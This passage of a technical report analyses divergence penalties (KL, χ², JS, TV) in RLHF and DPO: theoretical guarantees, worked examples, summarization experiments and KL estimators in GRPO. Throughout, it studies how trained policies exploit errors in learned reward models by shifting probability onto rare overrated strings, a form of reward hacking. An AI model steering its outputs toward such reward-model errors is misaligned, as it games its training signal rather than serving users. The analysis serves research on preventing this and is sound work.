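whose function has the derivative f'(ρ) = ρ + log ρ. The χ² part provides the pessimism. The KL part is there only to keep every probability above zero, so the guarantee is the same if it has a smaller positive weight.

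The earlier argument about the top-scoring response gives ρ + log ρ ≤ 1 + R/β, so no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 21, while the earlier KL limit, e^(R/β), is about 485 million.

Their main theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n comparisons, and for all comparison policies at once. Up to a constant factor,

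regret ≤ V e^(2R) · √(C^π* · L/n) + β · C^π* + V² e^(4R) · L/(βn), where L = log(|Π|/δ).

Here |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, and V limits how much the scores implied by any of those policies can differ between two responses. The three terms match those in the simpler derivation above. With the best β, the regret is at most proportional to √(C^π*/n).

The theorem requires that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R, and that the compared responses come from the reference policy. The network must also be able to represent the policy optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty. Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem violates this kind of condition, since their small reward model could not represent the true preferences. In that case v stops shrinking with more data, so the guarantee stops improving.

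The constants can be large. The factor e^(2R) is about 7.4 when R is 1 and 22,000 when R is 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model itself. When one response is far better than another, annotators choose it almost every time, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

The best β also depends on C^π*, which the developer doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n still gives a single-policy guarantee, but regret grows with C^π* instead of its square root. In some settings, a single coefficient achieves the better rate against every comparison policy, but the paper gives no way to find it from data.

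The limit V implies that no allowed policy has a density ratio much above V/β, so one could object that the guarantee comes mostly from V. Huang and colleagues answer that the optimal policy under their penalty already satisfies such a limit, so the assumption excludes nothing the method needs. The same restriction could exclude the optimal KL policy, whose density ratios can be near e^(R/β). Their analysis of the smoothed penalty doesn't need V.

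### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible responses, two of which are so rare that a dataset of n comparisons may not include them.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

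The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and the one in the last column, which swaps the rewards of the rare responses. For large n, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. When that happens, both functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

No method could reliably find the rare good response here. But always giving the safe response would earn ½, and the data cover that policy well, with a coverage coefficient of 2. A method with a single-policy guarantee should therefore do nearly as well as that policy when n is large. For each penalty, the table gives the lowest achievable regret against the safe response after the learner has picked the wrong reward function. The results for TV, JS and pure χ² follow from the optimal policies derived earlier.

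| Penalty | Best β at n = 10,000 | Lowest regret at n = 10,000 | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | above 1 | 0.25 | tends to 0.25 |
| JS | 0.97 | 0.14 | tends to 0.136 |
| KL | 0.11 | 0.0098 | falls as 1/√n |
| ½χ² + KL | 0.042 | 0.0003 | falls as (log n)/n |
| χ² | 0.125 | 0.0001 | falls as 1/n |

The mean squared error v is only 1/n in this example, so by that measure the reward model becomes nearly perfect as n grows. Even so, with the TV penalty, no β makes the safe response more likely than its original 50%. When β is below ½, the policy puts all its probability on the rare bad response, and the regret is ½. When β is between ½ and 1, the policy leaves the safe response at 50% and moves the remaining probability to the rare bad one, so the regret is ¼. When β is above 1, the policy doesn't change, and the regret is ¼ − 1/(2n).

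JS does better because it can shift probability from the common bad response to the safe one. This shift grows as β falls, but at a β of about 0.96 the rare bad response starts to take over. At that point the policy gives the safe response 73% of the time, and no β gives a higher rate when n is large.

KL does well at β = 1/log n, where its regret is close to 1/√n, but it needs a careful choice of β. At n = 10,000, the mixed penalty works best at β = 0.042, but a policy trained with KL at that value gives the rare bad response 94% of the time. The probability of the safe response drops from 50% to about 6%, and every response that appears in the data becomes less likely. Huang and colleagues connect this to DPO, where several groups have observed the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses falling during training.

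The reference policy in this example changes with n, because the rare responses have probability 1/(2n). With a fixed reference policy and only four responses, enough data would include all of them. A language model has so many responses with probabilities near 10^(−90) that no dataset ever includes them all.

### Why no single coefficient saves KL

An appendix to the χPO paper extends the example so that KL fails at every β. It adds a second, equally common prompt on which the reward model is exactly right. The safe response again has reference probability ½, but its reward is a small number z, and every other response has reward zero.

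The two prompts require different values of the coefficient β. On the original prompt, the KL-penalized policy avoids the rare bad response only if β is above about 1/(2 log n). On the new prompt, a β that large leaves the policy almost unaffected by the small reward difference z. Huang and colleagues set z = log 2/(2 log n), so that e^(z/β) is 2 when β = 1/(2 log n). The policy then gives the safe response only two thirds of the time on the new prompt, and less often if β is larger.

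With constant probability, the regret is provably at least 1/16 when β ≤ 1/(2 log n) and at least log 2/(16 log n) when β ≥ 1/(2 log n). Increasing n from ten thousand comparisons to a million lowers the second bound only from 0.0047 to 0.0031. χPO's guarantee on the same problem falls tenfold, because it is proportional to 1/√n.

This failure is much milder than TV's in the four-response example, where regret stayed near ¼. KL's regret can still go to zero, but each halving requires squaring the amount of data.

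DPO+SFT also fails on this construction. It adds an imitation loss to DPO so that the policy keeps giving typical reference responses. Its theory starts from a sound form of pessimism, in which the policy maximizes its reward under the least favorable reward function that fits the data. The practical version reverses the order of the two optimizations. This makes no difference if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it includes every average of its members, but the sets represented by neural networks generally aren't convex. Here the imitation loss doesn't distinguish the two reward functions either, so the learner may still choose the wrong one.

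### A summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on a standard summarization dataset, starting both from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged each final policy's summaries against a baseline, and the table gives average win rates and standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
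| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. DPO gets worse with more passes and collapses when β is ten times smaller, while χPO's win rate stays between 48% and 57% throughout. In a two-pass run, DPO peaked about halfway through the first pass and then declined.

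Comparing the methods at equal β gives χPO some advantage, because its penalty adds a χ² term to DPO's KL penalty. Its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL. When each method uses its best setting in the table, the difference is less than one percentage point, well within the noise. The results therefore suggest that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too much training better than DPO does, but not that it produces better summaries when both are well tuned. The experiment doesn't test TV or JS.

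### Guarantees for the penalized objective

Some newer results appear to need no coverage, but they measure success differently. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* compares the learned policy with the policy that maximizes E_π[r] − β · D_f(π‖π_ref), and includes the penalty when scoring both policies. We call the difference between their scores the penalized regret.

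If f is strongly convex, with a slope that rises at a rate of at least a, the number of samples needed to bring the penalized regret down to s is proportional to 1/(aβs), and coverage doesn't appear. A short argument shows why. The learned policy maximizes the objective with the fitted reward, so switching to the true optimum can only lower that objective. Let x be the difference between the two policies' density ratios for a response. Because of the penalty's curvature, the objective falls by at least the reference-average of aβx²/2. Using the true reward instead changes the comparison by at most the reference-average of |x · e|. Since |x · e| − aβx²/2 is never more than e²/(2aβ),

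penalized regret ≤ v/(2aβ).

Everything on the right is an average under the reference, where the data come from.

For KL the slope of f rises at a rate of 1/ρ, which has no positive minimum, so the argument fails. The paper proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable under KL. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the optimal policy's largest density ratio. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proof covers ratios up to e^(1/(4β)), or about 148 at β = 0.05. The paper also gives a KL method that applies the pessimism described above by subtracting a margin from each estimated reward, so its sample requirement depends on the coverage of the optimal policy alone. Simulations agreed with both results. Changing the reference's coverage shifted the penalized regret under KL but had almost no effect under χ² once the sample was moderately large.

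TV and JS are not strongly convex either. TV's function is linear on each side of 1, and the slope of JS's function increases at a rate of 1/(ρ(ρ + 1)), which is about 0.0001 when the ratio ρ is 100. No bounded divergence can be strongly convex, because strong convexity requires the slope to grow without limit as the ratio increases, and the slope of a bounded divergence approaches a finite limit.

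Low penalized regret doesn't imply high true reward. Suppose the reference policy finds the correct solution to a problem once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for that solution and 0 for everything else. With a χ² penalty at β = 0.05, even the optimal policy finds it only 11 times in a million. A learner that has never seen the solution and scores it 0 keeps the reference policy. Its penalized regret is only 0.000005, but its expected reward is almost 1 lower than that of a policy that always gives the solution.

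Coverage returns when one converts the result to true reward. For χ², a is 2, and the bound on penalized regret gives

regret ≤ β · χ²(π*‖π_ref) + v/(4β).

This is again a single-policy guarantee, slightly sharper than the one derived from pessimism. The bound depends on the comparison policy's coverage through that policy's penalty. In the example, the policy that always gives the correct solution has a χ² divergence of about a million, so the bound is useless unless β is tiny.

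### When the learner can ask for new labels

If annotators keep labelling the current policy's responses, they can correct a reward model that overrates a strange string as soon as the policy starts producing that string. Wu and colleagues study this online setting for a general f. In each round, the learner shows an annotator two responses, refits the reward model and updates the policy. Their optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to responses whose reward is uncertain, so that the policy tries them.

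They prove that the total penalized regret over T rounds grows only as log T, whichever of the allowed divergences the developer uses. The bound is proportional to

(K/β) · d · log T,

with further terms inside the logarithm. Here d measures how much new comparisons can reveal that earlier ones left open, and K is a constant that depends on f. Wu and colleagues define K using the inverse of f' and its derivative. Rewriting their definition in terms of the density ratio gives

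K = the maximum of 1/(ρ · f''(ρ)),

taken over all responses and all the optimal policies for reward functions that the learner might consider.

| Divergence | f''(ρ) | 1/(ρ · f''(ρ)) |
|---|---|---|
| KL + χ² | 1/ρ + 2 | 1/(1 + 2ρ) |
| KL | 1/ρ | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1/(2ρ^(3/2)) | 2√ρ |
| Forward KL | 1/ρ² | ρ |
| JS | 1/(ρ(ρ + 1)) | ρ + 1 |

The constant K is exactly 1 for KL, below 1 for the mixed penalty, and one more than the largest density ratio for JS. In the earlier example with a score gap of 2β, JS raised a response's probability from 10^(−6) under the reference to 0.84, a density ratio of 840,000. If the response's reference probability is 10^(−90), K is about 10^90, and for any feasible number of rounds T the logarithmic bound is no better than the trivial bound, which is proportional to T. K stays moderate under JS only if β is well above 1.44 times the range of rewards,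 which prevents low-probability responses from taking over but also keeps the policy near the reference. The theorem doesn't cover TV because f' has no inverse.

These are upper bounds, so a large K doesn't prove that JS performs badly. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the constant is necessary. A bounded penalty might have an advantage, because a policy that gives an overrated string 84% of the time will quickly receive labels for it. But the policy could then move to the next overrated string, and a language model has very many of them.

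Their simulations, which used ten possible actions, are inconclusive. They tested KL, KL + χ² and KL + forward KL, all of which have an infinite slope at infinity, and the two mixtures ended with smaller penalized regret than KL alone. But each penalty defines its own objective, so smaller penalized regret doesn't necessarily mean a higher true reward.

### Corrupted labels and inconsistent preferences

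*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends χPO's guarantee to unreliable labels. It keeps the mixed penalty but replaces the logarithmic loss on each comparison with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so one corrupted label that contradicts a confident prediction can have a large influence, whereas the squared loss never exceeds 1. A bounded loss therefore helps when fitting the labels, even though the penalty on the policy needs a steep slope.

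The method still needs only single-policy coverage when an adversary replaces a fraction of the labels and when annotators randomly flip their answers to protect their privacy. With a privacy parameter of 1, for example, each annotator reports the opposite of their true preference 27% of the time. The flipping rate is known, so the learner can correct for it. Zhou and colleagues find that corruption does more harm after the flipping than before it, because the correction then magnifies the corrupted labels too.

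All these guarantees for learning from comparisons assume that people choose according to underlying scores. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The goal is then a policy whose worst win rate against any other policy is as high as possible. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee in this setting. They construct two cases in which some ideal policy is at most twice as likely as the reference to give any response. Every algorithm remains a fixed distance from the ideal in at least one of these cases, however much data it has. An iterated version of χPO has a weaker guarantee, which also requires the data to cover a nearly best reply to every policy the learner could face.

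## Direct preference losses with a bounded divergence

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a policy directly to the comparisons. The divergence enters the loss through a single function, and changing that function adapts DPO to other divergences. With JS, the function has an upper limit, so the policy can fit a strong preference only by making the rejected response far less likely. The loss doesn't determine which other responses gain probability.

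### How a policy implies a reward

Solving the formula for the KL-optimal policy, π = π_ref · e^(r/β) / Z, for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log ρ(x, y) + β log Z(x).

Both responses to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels from the difference between their scores, and DPO minimizes the average of

−log σ(β log ρ_w − β log ρ_l),

where ρ_w and ρ_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The quantity β log ρ is a response's implicit reward. The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin, and a margin of 2.2 corresponds to a prediction that annotators will choose the preferred response 90% of the time.

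Wang and colleagues extend the method to other divergences under the name f-DPO. A direct derivation leaves the normalizing constant inside f', where it cancels for KL but not for most other divergences. The general optimality condition, r = β f'(ρ) + λ, avoids this problem because λ is simply added. It cancels from the difference, and the loss becomes

−log σ(β f'(ρ_w) − β f'(ρ_l)).

For this to work, f' must be invertible and must not have a finite value at a ratio of zero. TV fails because its f' takes only the values −½ and ½. The implicit reward would be the same for a response that had become 1% more likely as for one that had become a billion times more likely. The margin could never exceed β, so at β = 0.1 the predicted probability that annotators prefer the chosen response could never exceed 52.5%, even if every annotator preferred it. The gradient would also be zero at almost every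 ratio, so gradient descent could not train the policy.

χ² fails for a different reason. Its f' is −2 at a ratio of zero, so the optimal policy can drop a response completely, and the policy then doesn't reveal how low that response scored. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that f need not even be convex. If f' has a limit at zero, the method works exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

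This requirement concerns ratios near zero, while protection against rare responses depends on very large ratios. JS meets the requirement but doesn't give this protection, because its slope stays finite as the ratio goes to infinity. χ² gives the protection but fails the requirement. KL and the mixture of χ² and KL that χPO uses meet the requirement and also give the protection.

### The ceiling on the JS implicit reward

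Under JS, a response's implicit reward is

β log(2ρ / (1 + ρ)).

This is zero for a response whose probability hasn't changed, and it approaches β log 2, or about 0.69β, as the ratio grows. Under KL, doubling a response's probability adds exactly β log 2. So under JS, raising the preferred response's probability above its reference level by any amount adds less to the margin than a single doubling does under KL.

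The JS formula has no such limit for small ratios, where it is close to β log(2ρ). Each further halving of the rejected response's probability therefore adds about as much margin as it does under KL.

Suppose annotators choose the preferred response 90% of the time and β is 0.1. The margin should then be log 9 ≈ 2.2, or 22β. The table shows how much one response's probability would have to change to produce this margin if the other's stayed fixed.

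| Penalty | Raising only the preferred response | Lowering only the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 3.5 billion times | 3.5 billion times |
| ½χ² + KL | 20 times | 1.3 billion times |
| JS | impossible | 7.0 billion times |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | impossible | 144 times |
| Forward KL | impossible | 23 times |

Lowering a 300-token response's probability by a factor of seven billion means lowering each token's probability by only about 7%. Even if the preferred response's probability could rise without limit, JS would still require the rejected response's probability to fall by a factor of 3.5 billion.

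Every divergence with a finite slope at infinity puts a ceiling on the implicit reward, including forward KL, which is itself unbounded. But the implicit reward under forward KL is −β/ρ, which drops steeply as a response loses probability, so a modest reduction in the rejected response's probability is enough to produce a large reward margin. JS combines a ceiling at high ratios with reverse KL's gentle slope at low ones.

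The gradient shows the same imbalance. In a model with a separate parameter for each response, a small training step on one comparison between two very improbable responses raises log ρ_w in proportion to 1/(1 + ρ_w) and lowers log ρ_l in proportion to 1/(1 + ρ_l). Both factors start at ½, but as training continues the first falls toward 0 and the second rises toward 1. By the time the margin reaches 22β, the preferred response is 21 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one is about 3.7 billion times less likely. Under KL, each probability would have changed by a factor of about 59,000 at the same margin.

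Training may go well past that point. Many datasets record only one choice per pair, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

### Where the lost probability can go

Lowering the probability of a single rejected response frees almost no probability for other responses, since a 300-token response may have started near 10^(−90). But a language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of many other responses.

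Suppose both responses begin with the same sentence. The probability of that sentence is a factor in the probability of each response, and it cancels from the margin under KL but not under JS. If the preferred response is at its reference level and the rejected one is at 1% of its own, the JS margin is 3.9β. If the shared sentence then becomes ten times less likely, both ratios fall by a factor of ten and the margin rises to 4.5β, so the JS loss decreases even though both responses have become less likely. Under ½χ² + KL, the same change would reduce the margin from 5.6β to 4.7β, increasing the loss.

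If training lowers only the score of the shared opening, the softmax function redistributes the lost probability among the other openings in proportion to the probability they already had. Most of it goes to openings that were already likely, and a string with probability 10^(−90) gains almost nothing. Such a string could gain much more if the weights that training strengthens also raise its score.

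The loss would not directly oppose that, because it contains only the responses in the data. For example, the reference might answer a prompt with the preferred answer 30% of the time, the rejected answer 30%, and answers that nobody compared 40%. Under either KL or JS, one policy can fit the 90% preference exactly while giving the preferred answer 30% of the time and the uncompared answers almost 70%. Another can fit it equally well while giving the preferred answer 1% of the time and the uncompared answers almost 99%. Both policies almost never give the rejected answer.

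Pipano and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that the f-DPO loss stays the same if the original penalty covers only the responses in the data. They also show that, when f is convex, the optimal policies for that weaker objective give any probability left over from the labelled responses to the absent response with the highest reward, however rare it was under the reference.

So f-DPO approximates the penalized objective well only if the data cover the responses that matter. Even then, lowering the loss without fully minimizing it may not improve the objective. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which one policy has a lower DPO loss than another (0.59 versus 0.64) but a slightly lower win rate and a larger KL divergence from the initial model.

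The choice of divergence still affects how large a reward error a takeover by an absent string would imply. Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a string with reference probability 10^(−90) and shrinks everything else in proportion. At β = 0.1, its implicit reward for the string is 20.7 points higher than for ordinary responses under KL, but only 0.11 points higher under JS. Under JS, then, this policy is optimal for a reward function with an error of only about a tenth of a point.

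### Falling probabilities in practice

In the simple model with one parameter per response, a small DPO step on a single pair always makes the preferred response more likely, but in real networks preferred responses often become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and considers it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing. It can also be catastrophic, even when the model is trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. Two different one-token responses don't start with the same tokens, so the effect in that case must come from shared weights inside the network.

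*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses also fell on test data after DPO, and identifies similarity in meaning between the two responses as an important cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response's true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. The probability of a preferred response can therefore fall once the policy implies a higher chance of winning than the true one.

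These observations concern ordinary DPO, which uses a KL penalty. The shared-sentence example suggests that JS would add to the effect, but Wang and colleagues didn't report how the probabilities of preferred responses changed under JS. Some evidence also suggests that a ceiling alone doesn't make displacement worse. Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO, a loss with f(t) = (log t)²/2. Its implicit reward, β(log ρ)/ρ, peaks at 0.37β, which is lower than the ceiling under JS. It reaches this peak when a response has become e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and then declines.

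Llama 3 8B was trained on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, only 4.2% did, and the losses were smaller. This is likely because SquaredPO's function is steep at low ratios. When a preferred response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, the factor that multiplies its gradient rises from 1 to 33, which pushes the probability back up strongly. Under JS, the same fall raises the factor only from 0.5 to 0.91.

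GPT-4 also compared the trained models' summaries with those of the original model.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Pipano and colleagues used β = 0.01 for all three losses. This is a common choice for DPO, and they did not tune it for SquaredPO. At best, each method barely beat the original model. SquaredPO avoided the damage from overtraining, but the experiment gives little evidence that it produces better summaries.

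Pipano and colleagues also propose testing whether a function f resists displacement by checking that its minimum lies at a ratio of 1 or above. The KL function t log t fails this test because its minimum is at 1/e ≈ 0.37, while JS passes. But t log t − t + 1 has its minimum at 1, and it gives the same KL divergence and the same DPO loss as t log t. The result of the test therefore depends on how one writes f, so the test can't by itself determine how a loss behaves.

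### Comparisons between KL and JS

Wang and colleagues compared several versions of f-DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the original DPO settings. They measured accuracy on the preference comparisons and the variety of the generated text. Distinct-2, a measure of variety, is the number of different two-word sequences in the output divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

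| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Accuracy here is probably the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, as in the DPO code adapted for the experiments. That would measure agreement with the labels, not the quality of the text the model generates. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs, in which case the accuracies for KL and JS differ by a single pair.

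JS scores close to KL on every measure, perhaps because their implicit rewards behave similarly once a response has lost probability. Forward KL reaches a large margin after a much smaller change in the policy, which would explain why the trained policy keeps more variety and fits the labels less well. Wang and colleagues didn't tune β separately for each divergence in this experiment, so a smaller β might have brought the results for forward KL closer to the others.

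JS did better than KL when GPT-4 judged the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. GPT-4's judgments are a closer proxy for quality than accuracy on pairs is, but 80 questions are too few to establish a small difference.

In another test, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. The classifier defined the true reward, so there was no reward-model error for a policy to exploit. At β = 0.1, the model trained with JS produced text whose variety fell between that of the models trained with KL and forward KL.

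This test also included proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training became unstable when Wang and colleagues subtracted a JS or forward KL penalty from each sample's reward, so they also tried adding the penalty as a separate term in the loss, which worked better. The JS divergence is bounded when averaged over responses, but the JS penalty they computed for a single sample was not. It grew roughly in proportion to π_ref/π, so it could be very large when the policy produced a response that it had made much less likely.

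Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, compared penalties in PPO on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to a frozen network, with about 0.2% as many parameters as the network itself. A pool of language models compared the trained models' answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Each win rate against text-davinci-003 is an average over three runs.

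| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| KL, standard estimate | 46.7% |
| KL, with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |
| KL, lower-variance estimate | 49.0% |
| JS | 49.8% |

The judges were separate from the reward model used in training, so these win rates are better evidence of quality than the reward model's own score. JS had the highest win rate, 3.1 percentage points above the standard KL penalty. But switching to the lower-variance estimate, which still averages to the same KL divergence, accounted for 2.3 points. Much of JS's apparent advantage could therefore come from how training estimates the penalty rather than from the divergence itself.

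Sun and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.02 for every penalty. At that setting, their version of JS could subtract at most 0.007 points per token, while the standard KL penalty subtracts 0.14 for a token that has become 1,000 times more likely. The KL penalty may simply have been too strong, since removing it also helped. JS still did better than no penalty, but a KL penalty with a smaller coefficient might have as well.

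JS didn't do better on factual accuracy. In biographies of 183 people, 38.2% of the claims were correct with JS, 39.4% with KL and 38.4% with no penalty.

### Comparisons that use the divergence differently

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compares TV, JS, KL and χ² as measures of how far apart training has moved good and bad responses, so a larger value is better. It does not use them as penalties on distance from the reference. All versions keep the KL form of the implicit reward, β log ρ.

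For mathematics, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and checked its answers automatically. For safety, they used a learned reward model and a single score that combined resistance to harmful prompts with general usefulness. The safety scores below come from training on the learned reward alone.

| Divergence | Correct on MATH500 | Safety score, 7B model | Safety score, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
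| χ² | 61.7% | 54.6 | 27.2 |
| KL | 61.6% | 40.2 | 31.3 |
| JS | 61.9% | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| TV | 61.5% | 37.0 | 26.8 |

The 7B scores only partly fit the idea that χ² protects best and TV worst, because JS beats KL there. On the smaller model, KL beats χ², and the mathematics scores are nearly identical. Even a consistent ranking would be little evidence about penalties on rare responses, because these divergences don't compare the policy with the reference. *f-PO* (2024) has a similar limitation, since it minimizes an f-divergence between the policy and an optimal target policy. (*f-GRPO & Beyond* uses "reverse KL" for f(t) = −log t, which this report calls forward KL.)

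The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless describes JS as "often best for general alignment", but recommends starting with KL and switching to JS if the model is too conservative. The results above offer some support for trying JS but don't show that it is usually better.

### Why these tests would miss a rare response

In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the policy wrote 256 responses per step for about 100 steps, or about 25,600 in total. If the reference gives some kind of response once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing at least one example in that many samples is about 2.5%, unless training has already made it more likely. PPO can't reinforce a response that it never samples. A run this short could therefore end with a good win rate even if the reward model greatly overrated that kind of response and the exact JS optimum would produce it most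 of the time.

The adapters also restrict how the policy can change. Without any penalty, the policy's KL divergence grew to about six times its level under the standard KL penalty, but its win rate stayed between 47% and 49%. Sun and colleagues suspect that freezing most of the network itself acts as a penalty, but they lacked the hardware to test this by training all the weights.

The f-DPO experiments are limited in a different way, because they train no separate reward model and sample nothing during training. A rare string can therefore gain probability only through how the network generalizes from the labelled pairs. Average accuracy and variety wouldn't show a small gain. If a strange kind of answer made up 0.1% of a policy's output, a test with one answer to each of 805 prompts would include no such answers 45% of the time.

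A more direct test would use a reward model that overrates a known string and a reference policy that produces the string often enough for it to appear in training samples. The experimenters would tune β for each penalty on ordinary prompts, using a measure of true quality, and then count how often each trained policy produces the string.

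## Weak penalties on rare responses in practice, and the case for them

Training code with a "KL penalty" setting doesn't always apply the KL divergence. Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. GRPO's standard loss includes an estimate of KL, but the estimate's gradient is on average that of forward KL, whose slope at infinity is finite. The code can therefore penalize rare responses much less than the setting's name suggests. Some researchers argue that a weak penalty on these responses is an advantage.

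### What the K3 loss penalizes

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates KL from the tokens that the policy samples. Let ρ now be the density ratio of one sampled token, given the tokens before it. The simplest estimate, known as K1, is log ρ. The lower-variance estimate, K3, is

log ρ + 1/ρ − 1.

Both average to the KL divergence, because 1/ρ averages 1 over the policy's own samples. RLHF code based on PPO usually subtracts K1 from the reward. GRPO instead puts K3 in the loss and differentiates it, which gives

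∇K3 = (1 − 1/ρ) · ∇log π = (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇log π.

∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities always sum to 1. That leaves the average of −(π_ref/π) · ∇log π under the policy, which equals the average of −∇log π under the reference. This is the gradient of forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

Tang and Munos (2025) derive this result in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, though they call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse KL. Changing the policy changes both which tokens it samples and the estimate for each token, but differentiating the estimate captures only the second effect. They consider the remaining regularization accidental, because it comes entirely from the 1/ρ − 1 term, which is there to reduce noise. K1 lacks this term, so putting K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average.

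For any smooth f-divergence, the correct gradient is the average of f'(ρ) · ∇log π over the policy's samples. The multiplier f'(ρ) determines how strongly the penalty pushes each sampled token's probability up or down, and adding a constant to it doesn't change the average gradient. In the table, positive values lower the token's probability and negative values raise it.

| Density ratio of the token | K3 in the loss | KL | JS |
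|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.69 |
| 1/1,000 | −999 | −6.91 | −6.22 |

When training raises a token's probability, the K3 loss pulls it back with a strength of at most 1. If the probability rises from one in a million to 10%, the KL pull is 11.5, and if it rises from one in a trillion to 10%, the KL pull is 25.3. The K3 pull is almost exactly 1 in both cases.

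The K3 loss can push suppressed tokens up with unlimited weight. Suppose the reference gives a token 10% of the time and the policy gives it once in 10,000 samples. In nearly every sample, the K3 loss has no effect on that token, but occasionally it pushes the token up with a weight of 999. The average push is moderate, but it comes from rare, very large updates.

### Penalties that treat each token separately

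Each token also affects which tokens can follow it, so the full KL gradient multiplies a token's ∇log π by the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* and Tang and Munos both point out that a loss made of separate per-token KL terms uses only the token's own log-ratio.

This omission matters a great deal for a long, improbable string. One column of the table is for the string that Kwa and colleagues found, assuming that it has 133 tokens, each with a reference probability of about one in 24,000, and that the policy can leave the string at any point and give an ordinary answer instead. The other column is for a kind of answer that depends on a single unusual opening token with a reference probability of one in a million. Both columns show how far such an answer must outscore ordinary ones for the updates to balance when the policy produces it half the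 time, and both assume a separate parameter for each token choice.

| Implementation | Gap for the opening token | Gap for the 133-token string |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 13.8β | 1,340β |
| Per-token KL in the loss | 13.8β | 18β |
| K3 in the loss | 2β | 266β |

With per-token KL, the penalties for the 133 tokens don't accumulate, so the string needs only a slightly larger lead than its rarest tokens would need individually. Its actual lead is 38β at β = 0.05, so this penalty wouldn't keep it out.

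The K3 loss does better on the string for a different reason. Under this loss, the policy keeps a chance of leaving the string at each position, equal to about β divided by the reward it would lose by leaving, and these chances add up over 133 positions. This resistance depends on the string's length and not on its rarity, so it would be the same if every token were a million times rarer. It would mostly disappear if the reward model overrated a family of strange answers with flexible wording. In that case the opening-token column is the better guide, and K3 offers the least resistance.

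### Tests of the estimators

Tang and Munos tested the estimators on a toy problem with 100 possible responses. A policy trained with the K3 loss settled at the forward KL optimum, and taking more samples per update didn't bring it to the KL optimum. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with β = 0.001. K3 and the correct per-token gradient gave similar rewards at each level of KL. This is expected when the policy stays close to the reference, because KL and forward KL have the same curvature at a ratio of 1.

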